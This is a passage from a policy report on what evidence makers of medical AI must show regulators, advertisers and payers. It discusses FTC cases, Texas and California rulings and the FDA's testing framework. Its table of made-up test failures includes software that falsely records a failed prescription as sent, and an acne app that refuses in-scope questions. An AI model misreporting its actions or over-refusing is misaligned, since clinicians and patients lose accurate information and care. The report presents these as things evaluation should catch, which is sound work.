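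The developer gains most directly if others accept the claim, and it can recover the cost of a trial from later sales. Patients are too scattered to pay for a trial, and they cannot meaningfully consent to a risk that no one has measured. A patient can decide whether to take a drug known to cause a severe reaction in one patient in 10,000, but cannot weigh the unknown error rate of an app when texting it about a fever.

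A developer that must supply evidence should not be free to choose which evidence to supply, because a developer that runs its own tests may publish only the flattering ones. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model may lack important records, but placing the burden of proof on the seller at least gives that company a reason to demand them from the model's owner.

The precautionary principle supports the same allocation of the burden of proof. Under its best-known form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that may be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions require whoever proposes a risky activity to prove that it is safe.

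Medicine has applied a version of this idea to drugs for decades, and *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2025) extends it to generative AI. Matsubara argues that generative AI, judged as a new drug, has not passed even a phase I trial, which tests safety, and that authors should use it only modestly until someone confirms that it is safe. But Matsubara is discussing medical papers, where the feared harm is that doctors will lose the ability to write, and where waiting harms nobody. Matsubara accepts that regulators may relax the rules for urgently needed treatments. This exception could cover much of what AI doctor companies want to do.

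Some researchers in AI governance would apply a similar rule to the most advanced AI systems in general. Under their proposals for "affirmative safety", a developer would have to present evidence that its system keeps certain risks below a level set by a regulator before it could build or release the system. Nobody would first have to prove that the system was dangerous. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) also draws on the precautionary principle, but starts from evolution. It argues that the long-term value of general intelligence is uncertain, because humans are the only species that has it and already face dangers of their own making, and that this uncertainty is a reason to be obliged to create AGI cautiously. Affirmative safety is more useful to a regulator reviewing an application because it sets a threshold that a developer could meet, whereas Klotz's duty of caution gives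 no indication of what evidence would satisfy it.

The best-known criticism of strong precaution, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that it forbids every option. Releasing an untested product may cause serious harm, but so may withholding a good one, and a principle that prohibits both gives no guidance.

### The case against waiting

Withholding a good medical product harms patients. In the Los Angeles Times, Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the AI care company Counsel Health, describes patients who run out of essential medicines and urinary infections that spread to the kidneys because they weren't treated promptly. Only 1% of patients with heart failure receive the recommended combination of drugs, and more than half die within five years. Zikry argues that many Americans "are choosing between AI and nothing".

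If a system would prevent 100 deaths a year, 200 more people will die if it is delayed by two years. No one can identify those 200 people, and no one will hold a hearing about them, but a regulator that approves a harmful product can expect a hearing. Officials who respond to blame will therefore tend to set the standard too high, even if they are conscientious.

A strict standard may not keep patients away from untested AI. Zikry cites data showing that one in three Americans already consult chatbots about symptoms and care, twice as many as a year earlier. Rules that hold back a product built for medical use leave these people with general chatbots, whose makers claim no medical purpose and have not proved anything to the FDA.

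Human clinicians do not have to be perfect. No doctor has to pass a randomised trial before seeing patients, and experienced radiologists can read the same image differently, as Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, sets the standard at outcomes comparable to, or better than, those of established clinical practice. A regulator that demanded near-zero errors from software would reject products that are safer than the care people get today.

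AI models now improve within months, which makes trials difficult in a way they were not for older devices. American rules require a well-controlled study to use a device with a standardised design and performance, so the developer has to freeze one version for the trial. After a two-year study, the FDA might approve a system weaker than one that patients can use free on their phones.

The critics argue against requiring perfection, and the law already does not require it. The standard of reasonable assurance allows for some errors, and the FDA considers whether a device's probable benefits and risks compare well with those of existing treatment. But comparing software with doctors on error alone leaves out supervision and scale. Doctors train under supervision for years before they practise alone, and a doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients, while the same blind spot in software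 can affect a million patients in a month.

The argument that patients would otherwise go without care is true of some patients and not of others, but an approved product usually reaches both groups. A wrong answer can also be worse than none. A woman with a kidney infection might be worried enough to go to an emergency department, but stay at home if an app tells her to rest. Zikry does not ask regulators to lift the burden of proof from developers. The Los Angeles Times essay calls for independent, third-party evidence of safety and effectiveness before any clinical AI is deployed, and for compulsory tests of whether attackers can manipulate it. Mesko, who would like to see autonomous prescribing, also wants prospective clinical studies first and expects them to take years.

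The point about chatbots is harder to answer. When products with a declared medical purpose face strict rules and products without one face almost none, companies benefit from being vague about what they sell. Regulators could extend their oversight to chatbots that recommend treatment in practice. They could also compare a new medical product with the chatbot its patients would otherwise use, and approve it more readily if it does better. The developer would still supply the evidence in either case, but until regulators act, delays in approving medical products do real harm.

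Practical measures can partly address the problem of frozen versions. A developer can agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make, as UpDoc did, and rerun a stored set of test cases on each new version. The FDA is also considering accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, which would shorten the wait. None of these measures will help much if the new version is effectively a new product.

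### Setting the standard by what is at stake

Elementary decision theory offers a way to decide how strong the evidence must be. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of accepting it if it is true, and H the harm of accepting it if it is false. Both are relative to what would happen without the product. Accepting the claim brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worth accepting when the benefit is larger:

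p × B > (1 − p) × H, which gives p > H/(H + B)

If the harm is nine times the benefit (H = 9B), the threshold is 0.9, so the regulator should be more than 90% sure.

Suppose the telehealth assistant prevents two hospital admissions per 1,000 patients by treating infections sooner if it works as claimed, but causes 18 by sending seriously ill people home if the claim is false. These figures are invented to illustrate what changes the threshold. In the table, "prior approval" means that a clinician must approve each answer before the patient receives it.

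| Situation | B | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review; patients have other care | 2 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Prior approval prevents 16 of the 18 admissions | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Prior approval prevents only 6 of the 18 | 2 | 12 | 0.86 |
| No review; patients have no other care | 6 | 18 | 0.75 |
| Prior approval prevents 16 of the 18; patients have no other care | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |

Supervision lowers H only to the extent that supervisors catch errors. If a clinician approves nearly everything, the threshold barely changes. Supervision can also reduce B. If patients wait so long for approval that half the benefit disappears, B falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold in the second row rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

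B is higher for patients who lack other care, because the product replaces a longer wait or no treatment. The average benefit falls if people who have a doctor also use the product. If a fifth of the users lack other care, the average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.8, and the threshold without review is about 0.87. A company that relies on the access argument should therefore be willing to limit the product's intended use to patients who lack access. It should also check that the product works for them, since an assistant whose main safeguard is to send people for a same-day examination is of little use in a county where nobody can examine them.

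At a threshold of 0.25, the regulator can accept supervised use even when the claim is probably false, because a false claim does limited damage under supervision. This result does not entitle the company to present its claim as established.

The regulator can also use the rule to decide when to ask for more evidence. For the patients with no other care and no review, suppose the regulator puts p at 0.8, just above the threshold of 0.75. Accepting the product at once would prevent an average of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 18, or 1.2, admissions per 1,000 patients. Now suppose a trial would pass 95% of systems that meet the claim and 10% of those that do not. A pass would raise p to about 0.97. Waiting for the trial and accepting the product only after a pass would prevent an average of 0.8 × 0.95 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 18, or 4.2, admissions per 1,000 later patients.

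Waiting thus leads to 1.2 extra admissions for every 1,000 patients who go without the product during the trial, and prevents 3.0 for every 1,000 who come afterwards. If the trial holds the product back from 1,000 patients, the admissions prevented offset the extra ones after another 400 patients. On these figures, a quick trial is well worth running even where the need is greatest, but not one that takes many years or cannot tell good systems from bad.

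These numbers can give a false sense of precision. Real claims are seldom simply true or false, since a system may miss 1%, 3% or 10% of emergencies, with different consequences at each rate. Developers will also tend to overestimate p and B. A regulator can limit this by setting B, H and the threshold before the results arrive, and leaving the developer to supply the evidence for p. The developer then has the burden of proof for every product, but the threshold depends on the product, and is different for an acne cream than for a blood thinner.

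The FDA weighs much the same factors, but by judgement rather than with a formula. They include the size of the benefit, the need for the product and the effectiveness of safeguards. The FDA also considers how much uncertainty patients are willing to accept, which the formula leaves out. This matters for fairness, because a lower threshold where care is scarce means that poor and rural patients receive products with weaker evidence, and they should have a say in whether that is better than waiting.

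### What hospitals, clinicians and payers must show

A developer can prove its claim only for the conditions it tested, and it does not choose where each customer installs the product. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system should therefore have to show that its own patients, equipment and staffing resemble those in the developer's studies. Where they differ, the hospital should obtain further evidence or restrict the system to the kinds of patients the developer tested. This requirement is reasonable because only the hospital has its own records, just as only the developer has the training records.

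The AI Act will put some of this into law. Organisations that deploy high-risk AI must ensure that the people overseeing it are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Parliament's health committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. A hospital with technical staff can meet these duties more easily than a two-doctor practice, which will probably have to rely on the developer or a larger network for the checks.

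Clinicians carry part of the burden of proof because they make the final decision. In the deployments that Obuchowicz and colleagues reviewed, the physician always combined the software's output with the rest of the clinical picture and remained responsible for the diagnosis. Clinicians who use a product as its label directs can rely on the maker's evidence of its performance. Those who ask a general chatbot for a dose, or use a tool for adults on a child, have no such evidence and must justify the choice themselves. It would be unfair to extend this burden to faults that no clinician could detect, such as a silent change in the underlying model.

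Payers ask for different proof than regulators do. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, generally pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary, so FDA clearance does not guarantee payment. An insurer may want to know whether the product improves health compared with the care it already funds, and at what cost. A maker can obtain a 510(k) without answering either question. Payers can also weaken the standard. Arnold & Porter report that CMS has introduced a payment model, ACCESS, that increases reimbursement for digital health. Clinics will have a reason to adopt AI before anyone has shown that it works if such payments reward the number of patients enrolled. If payment instead depends on patients' blood pressure or hospital admissions, the developer or the clinic loses money when the claim turns out to be false.

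## What companies may advertise before the claim is proved

Patients and hospitals often see a claim of general AI capability in an advertisement before any regulator or insurer has examined the product. Most American advertisements need no government approval before they run. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it, a duty known as advertising substantiation.

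### The evidence a company must already hold

The duty covers objective claims, meaning claims that evidence could confirm or refute. Suppose the telehealth company advertises that its assistant "spots urgent infections as reliably as a family doctor". That is an objective claim, and an advertisement showing the app replacing a doctor at a patient's bedside would imply much the same thing. A company needs evidence for every reasonable reading of its advertisement, including implied ones.

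The amount of evidence a company needs depends on its claim. A company that writes "studies show" must have such studies. If an advertisement mentions no particular support, the company needs a "reasonable basis". To decide how much evidence that requires, the FTC (1984) considers the type of claim, the product, the cost of obtaining evidence and the amount that experts in the field think reasonable. It also weighs the consequences of a false claim against the benefits of a true one, which are similar to H and B in the earlier formula. Claims about health or safety need scientific evidence, according to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*.

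Evidence gathered after an advertisement runs does not excuse the company. If the telehealth company runs its advertisement in January and completes its first trial in June, the advertisement was unlawful even if the trial succeeds. The FTC may still decide not to sue over a claim that has turned out to be true, or may impose a narrower order.

The FTC (1983) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The agency does not need to prove actual injury (*MLM Law Library*), so it can act before anyone is hurt. Patients who want compensation need a separate legal claim.

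The FTC still has to prove what the advertisement conveyed and that the company's support for it was inadequate. But it does not have to test the product, which makes the rule well suited to broad claims about AI. Testing whether a system matches doctors across medicine would take large trials, but the FTC can find out whether the company ever ran such trials by demanding its documents. The rule's weakness is that the company holds the evidence, and nobody checks it unless the FTC asks. The FDA can also treat an advertisement as evidence of a product's intended use, which further constrains device makers.

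### A robot lawyer that no lawyer had tested

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website credited the Los Angeles Times with praise that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page letter containing that phrase. If the subscriber raised further questions, the chatbot gave an irrelevant stock reply.

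The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It said that employees had not checked the accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had not hired a lawyer to do so. The FTC could bring this charge without measuring how often the documents failed. It separately charged that some claims were false, including the claim that the service could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address.

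The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not advertise that its service performs like a human lawyer or any other professional unless the company has evidence that meets the standards of the relevant field. It must also keep any test results that contradict its advertising. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

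The order binds only DoNotPay, but it defines professional services to include medical and psychological ones, so it indicates what the FTC would probably ask of the maker of an "AI doctor". The FTC (2025) announced that commissioners from both parties approved the order 5–0.

### An error rate without a unit

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.) At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the company also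 marketed the software to hospitals as writing notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate". A hospital could have learned little even from an accurate rate unless it knew what counted as severe, who judged severity, and what the 100,000 items were. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, those 5.4 million contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations. If it is per sentence, and a summary has 20 sentences, they could contain more than 1,000.

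Confirming such a low rate would also take a lot of work. To be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours.

The September 2024 settlement addresses the missing definition by requiring Pieces to disclose what its metrics mean when it advertises them or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces must also ensure that hospital staff know how far to rely on the software. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI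 Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces said in a press release that this was not a financial settlement.

Pieces denies wrongdoing and maintains that its rate was accurate, so the settlement did not establish the true error rate. A hospital can now at least find out what the advertised rate measures. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement ends after five years and that the state can rescind it after one.

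### Names that promise autonomy

From May 2021, Tesla's website called the driver assistance in its cars "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, objected that cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published those words and still could not in December 2025 (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Better testing could not have proved these claims, because the cars lacked the ability Tesla advertised.

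Tesla argued that it had told buyers many times to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). An administrative law judge rejected this defence and found that the name Autopilot "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

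The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would suspend neither licence. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

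Tesla has nevertheless sued to reverse the decision and recover both names. It argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear statements that they do not make the car autonomous (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026). It also complains that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied on one law professor (KFI AM 640, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*, 2026). Press coverage has not yet mentioned a ruling.

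The complaint about witnesses has some merit, since a survey of drivers would have been better evidence of how they understood the words. But the legal question is whether the words were likely to mislead, and "no action required" is hard to reconcile with the requirement that drivers stay alert.

On 16 October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions against Tesla over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Customers who each lost a modest sum seldom sue alone, so such a ruling leaves more of the work of policing such claims to regulators.

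### Titles that only people may hold

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts medical titles rather than requiring evidence of capability. The state already reserved terms such as "M.D." for licence holders, and AB 489 makes those rules enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids any wording in an AI system's advertising or output that implies a licensed person is providing the care or advice. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Lopez, a board-certified psychiatrist" would break this law even if studies showed its advice was accurate, because accuracy does not substitute for a licence. The professional licensing boards enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

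How the law applies to the phrase "AI doctor" is open to argument. A company can argue that everyone understands from the word "AI" that no human doctor is involved. A licensing board can answer that California restricts the word "doctor" itself when an advertisement uses it to imply a physician's licence. A company could avoid the question by advertising "expert-level diagnosis" without a title. AB 489 would probably not cover that phrase, but the substantiation rule would.

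### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

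A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding that a company broke the law. The reported demands do not single out medical claims, but they could matter for medicine because many health products run on these companies' models. If the FTC examines what the developers told customers about safety, the developers will have to show what evidence they had at the time.

### Designed autonomy beside marketed autonomy

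*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators require makers to disclose both the level of autonomy a system was designed for and the level its marketing suggests. Makers would also have to demonstrate the advertised abilities under the human oversight the system will have in practice. A comparison of designed and marketed autonomy might look like this for three products.

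| Product | Autonomy in the marketing | Autonomy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driver assistance | Trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | A driver must supervise throughout |
| Nolla's skin app | "First ever end-to-end AI doctor" | Physicians approve every prescription in the pilot's opening stage |
| UpDoc's insulin software | "Physician-grade agentic AI" | The software calculates doses from a clinician's rule and by default changes them by no more than 20% |

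The proposal is based on interviews, held between August and December 2025, with 20 people in the United States who build, install or use medical AI. Nearly all of them said that the systems in use needed continuing human oversight. One described current systems as "0% autonomous", and another said that "agentic", the industry's term for AI that acts on its own, was "kind of a buzzword".

The interviews are good evidence that specialists see a gap between marketing and practice, but they cannot show how common the gap is. The researchers recruited some participants by referral, and most worked at academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions. Few spoke for patients or regulators. The interviews also predate the 2026 pilots. The researchers did not test whether such a disclosure would change what a hospital buys or how closely a clinician checks the output.

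The proposal is incomplete because a system's designed autonomy can differ from the autonomy a regulator permits. A company could truthfully disclose that its product is designed to prescribe alone, even if the rules required a physician to approve each prescription. The disclosure should therefore also include permitted autonomy, and it needs an agreed scale. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5, but medicine has no equally accepted scale, and the people interviewed did not agree on what "agentic" means. Until such a scale exists, makers could state in plain words what a clinician must do before the output reaches a patient.

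### Slogans, disclaimers and delay

The FTC generally does not act against statements of opinion or "puffery", meaning exaggeration so obvious that ordinary customers do not take it seriously. "Superintelligence" may qualify, since it has no agreed test and Microsoft wrote only of a path towards it. Because AGI-like claims are vague, they are hard to punish as well as hard to prove.

Context can remove this protection. "Robot lawyer" also sounds like a slogan, but the FTC read it together with DoNotPay's other promises and concluded that the company was claiming to match a human lawyer. A company that put "medical superintelligence" next to a diagnostic score in an advertisement to patients would take a similar risk. The FTC considers how an advertisement affects the people it targets, and someone who is seriously ill may take literally a claim that an investor would discount. A slogan is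 much harder to challenge when it stands alone or when an executive uses it in an interview.

Developers can fairly say that they need to describe their ambitions and that a small company cannot pay for a trial before every statement it publishes. The FTC's rule partly allows for this by considering the cost of evidence and the value of truthful claims. A company with one good study can advertise what the study found without calling its product a doctor.

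Disclaimers protect a maker only if they change what customers understand. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, accurate fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline, and the judge in California took a similar view of Tesla's warnings. Yet the DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a name that contradicts itself. A commenter on the DoNotPay case asked for compulsory disclaimers, but the FTC declined and relied on the company's duty to hold evidence for its claims (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, 2025). That approach is probably better for medical products, because a frightened patient who has just read "AI doctor" may skip the line below it, "not a substitute for medical advice", and a company can add that line without testing anything.

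Delay is the most serious limit on enforcement, because an order that takes three years will often concern a version of an AI product that nobody uses any more. California's bar association, which regulates lawyers, began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021, and two months later the chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer. The company was still using the phrase in November 2023, and the FTC's order came in January 2025. Electrek reports that Tesla pointed out in its defence that the DMV had known about its two product names since 2014 and 2016.

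The penalties have also been small. DoNotPay's $193,000 payment equals the price of about 5,400 of its two-month subscriptions, and Tesla kept both of its licences. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek civil penalties if the company had already received formal notice that the practice is unlawful. The FTC's notice on substantiation serves this purpose.

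The FTC used to demand evidence from whole industries at a time, in what it called "rounds". It had stopped by 1984 because the rounds were costly and helped enforcement little or no more than investigating companies case by case. A demand sent only to companies that advertise an "AI doctor" would be far narrower, and it could show within weeks which of them had ever compared their product with a doctor.

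## Testing a system before it treats patients

The FTC can find out whether a company ever compared its product with a doctor, but it does not design the comparison. For medical devices, that is the FDA's job. On 18 August 2026, the FDA set out its ideas for generative AI in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

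Lawyers and consultants disagree about that power. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes and that only those for monitoring after sale may need new powers.

Formal rules may be some way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later. Mondaq reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, has said companies should expect one broad guidance on generative AI and narrower ones on difficult topics. For now, companies can use the new discussion paper to guess what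 the FDA will want, but there is no guarantee that following it will be enough.

The agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA, which represents American physicians, has called for risk-based oversight, and few commenters are likely to object. The harder disagreements are over how to measure the risk and what a test result would prove.

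### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid. The horizontal axis shows what the function does. At the low end, the function only gives information, such as a heart disease risk score. Further along, it directs someone to act, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The vertical axis shows how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

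Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the agency's examples, including these three.

| Function | What it does | What a wrong output could do | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Directs the patient to act | The itching lasts longer | Low |
| Advises on changing a dose of basal (long-acting) insulin | Directs the patient to act | Blood sugar falls dangerously low | High |
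| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own | Acts alone | A patient whose stroke is a bleed may die | Highest |

The poison ivy software and the insulin software both only give advice, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the consequences of an error. Autonomy alone does not put a product in the top corner either. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below the stroke software, because a mistake about strep usually does less damage.

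Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, in which risk depends on the probability and severity of harm. Greater autonomy raises the probability, because an error is more likely to reach the patient when nobody can stop it. A product whose supervisor approves everything therefore belongs further right on the grid than its paperwork would place it.

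A function's risk also depends on who uses it. Patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists, as Arnold & Porter explain. A measurement can be risky even if it doesn't tell anyone what to do, because users often cannot check it. According to Mondaq, the FDA is considering judging risk over whole, realistic conversations, because a conversation can shift from giving information to giving instructions. The agency also acknowledges that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive.

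A test should also count errors of caution, such as sending people to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose 1,000 people consult a symptom checker and 20 of them need emergency care. Software that sends all 1,000 to hospital would get full marks on a test that counted only missed emergencies. But 980 people would wait and pay for emergency care they didn't need, and the crowding might delay treatment for some of the 20.

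Developers mostly accept the two axes but want to know how the FDA would place a product on them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the grid as a way to think about risk but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for using it. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products to avoid stricter regulation. For example, a chatbot might say "people with these symptoms usually need care today" instead of "go to a clinic today" and be regulated less, even though patients would do the same thing. The FDA rightly wants to look at substance rather than wording, but two reviewers can still differ about substance, so published examples would help both reviewers and manufacturers.

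The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. Among tools that patients use, one that prepares questions for next month's appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a medicine now. The risk in both cases depends on whether a qualified person sees the output before anyone acts on it, and the FDA could make that the criterion.

Covington notes that the grid does not determine whether a function is a medical device, how much evidence each part requires, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. Device status already has commercial consequences. MedTech Dive reports that the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give wellness recommendations, and said that the feature needed no premarket submission.

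UpDoc's insulin software shows that the grid and the legal route are only loosely connected. Insulin advice ranks high on the grid, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc through a 510(k) without new clinical testing. The clinician's dosing rule and the 20% limit on changes had removed much of the danger. A grid based only on the task and the severity of a mistake would leave out those limits, so a maker should get credit for them if it has tested whether they hold.

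### Testing the product rather than the model

The FDA would assess "the final user-facing device", set up as patients or clinicians will use it, and not the foundation model alone (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A company building a product on the model adds instructions, connects it to records or guidelines, filters its answers and designs the interface. The law firm WSGR points out that each of these can change performance, so the model's benchmark scores are unlikely to establish that the product is competent.

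*AusClinBench* (2026) measured the effect of one of these additions. The benchmark scores language models against current Australian clinical rules, such as the conditions under which the national medicines scheme pays for a drug. Models scored between 51.5% and 92.7% without the relevant rule, and supplying it changed a model's score by up to 36 percentage points. Two products that use the same model could therefore differ greatly in safety if only one looks up the rule before answering.

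Adding a filter can also make a good model less safe. A company might block any mention of suicide, for example, and so prevent the model from directing a suicidal patient to help. Testing the model without the filter would not reveal this.

Testing models still helps developers choose one. In *AusClinBench*, the rate of confident wrong answers ranged from 6.6% to 47.8% across models, and a developer would need a strong reason to build on one at the upper end. *AusClinBench* proposes treating the model as an ingredient with its own safety measure, and cautions that the scores are not evidence about any finished product.

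Device makers often lack the information such a measure would need. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which the owner of a foundation model describes its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the owner's permission. The agency concedes that model owners have "limited incentive to disclose", and a large AI company may see little benefit in opening its records for a small customer. Covington stresses that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product with or without such a file.

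### Ten things to test

Testers could run older medical software on a representative sample of its possible inputs, but a chatbot's range of inputs is far too large for that. Even a program that asked only 20 yes-or-no questions could receive more than a million combinations of answers, and patients write to chatbots in free text. The FDA looks for a solution in medical training, where examiners test doctors' knowledge and reasoning on a sample of cases and infer how they would handle the rest.

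The FDA proposes ten elements in four groups, and testers would choose among them based on a product's use and risk. Innolitics lists what the agency would want to examine under each. The failures in the table below are made-up examples.

| Group | Element | What a failure could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | A man's "indigestion" spreads to his arm over several messages, and the software keeps reassuring him |
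| Safety | Staying within scope | An acne app advises on antidepressants after the user pleads with it |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring | The software presents an outdated guideline as settled fact |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and doing the task | It recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy to a pregnant woman |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | It settles on migraine without asking whether the headache began suddenly |
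| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | It reads 154 pounds as 154 kilograms and more than doubles a dose |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The advice is correct, but the patient misunderstands it |
| Generalizability | Robustness | The advice changes when the patient lists the same symptoms in another order |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | It misses more heart attacks among people who write in a dialect |
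| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting safely | The pharmacy's system returns an error, and the software records the prescription as sent |

The agentic element applies only to systems that plan and carry out several steps, such as ordering a test, reading the result and booking a visit. The FDA would want such a system to stop for a human decision before doing anything irreversible.

Traditional medical examinations mostly test knowledge, which is one row of the table. The other rows include ways a knowledgeable system can easily fail. Excessive caution is also a failure, as when an acne app refuses to discuss acne, which is within its scope.

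*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme of accuracy, safety and usefulness. Usefulness includes whether people can act on the advice in real life, which none of the FDA's ten elements is devoted to. The telehealth assistant could therefore pass all ten and still be of little use in a county without a clinic.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information, choosing treatment and recognising when to escalate. Those tasks are nearly the same as several of the FDA's elements, so the dispute is mainly about what a pass means. The Chamber has a good point, because a company whose product passed tests on sore throats could advertise an "FDA-assessed competent AI doctor" even if the agency knew nothing about how well it handles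 chest pain. Any certificate should list the tasks and patients tested beside the result.

Lenz's more basic complaint is that benchmarking and clinical confirmation resemble what device makers already call verification and validation, and that the paper does not explain how a maker should derive its pass marks. This omission matters because there is no obvious way to combine the ten scores. Suppose a product scores 99% on nine elements and 60% on recognising emergencies. Its average is about 95%, but it misses two emergencies in five. The FDA would need to set a separate minimum for each safety element, strictest where a failure does the most harm.

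### Who marks the answers

Advice to a worried patient is harder to grade than multiple-choice answers because it can take many acceptable forms. The FDA would want makers to set their methods and passing scores in advance, and to use expert graders who are independent of both the maker and the model's developer. It is open to makers using a language model as the grader, with the same expectations of independence.

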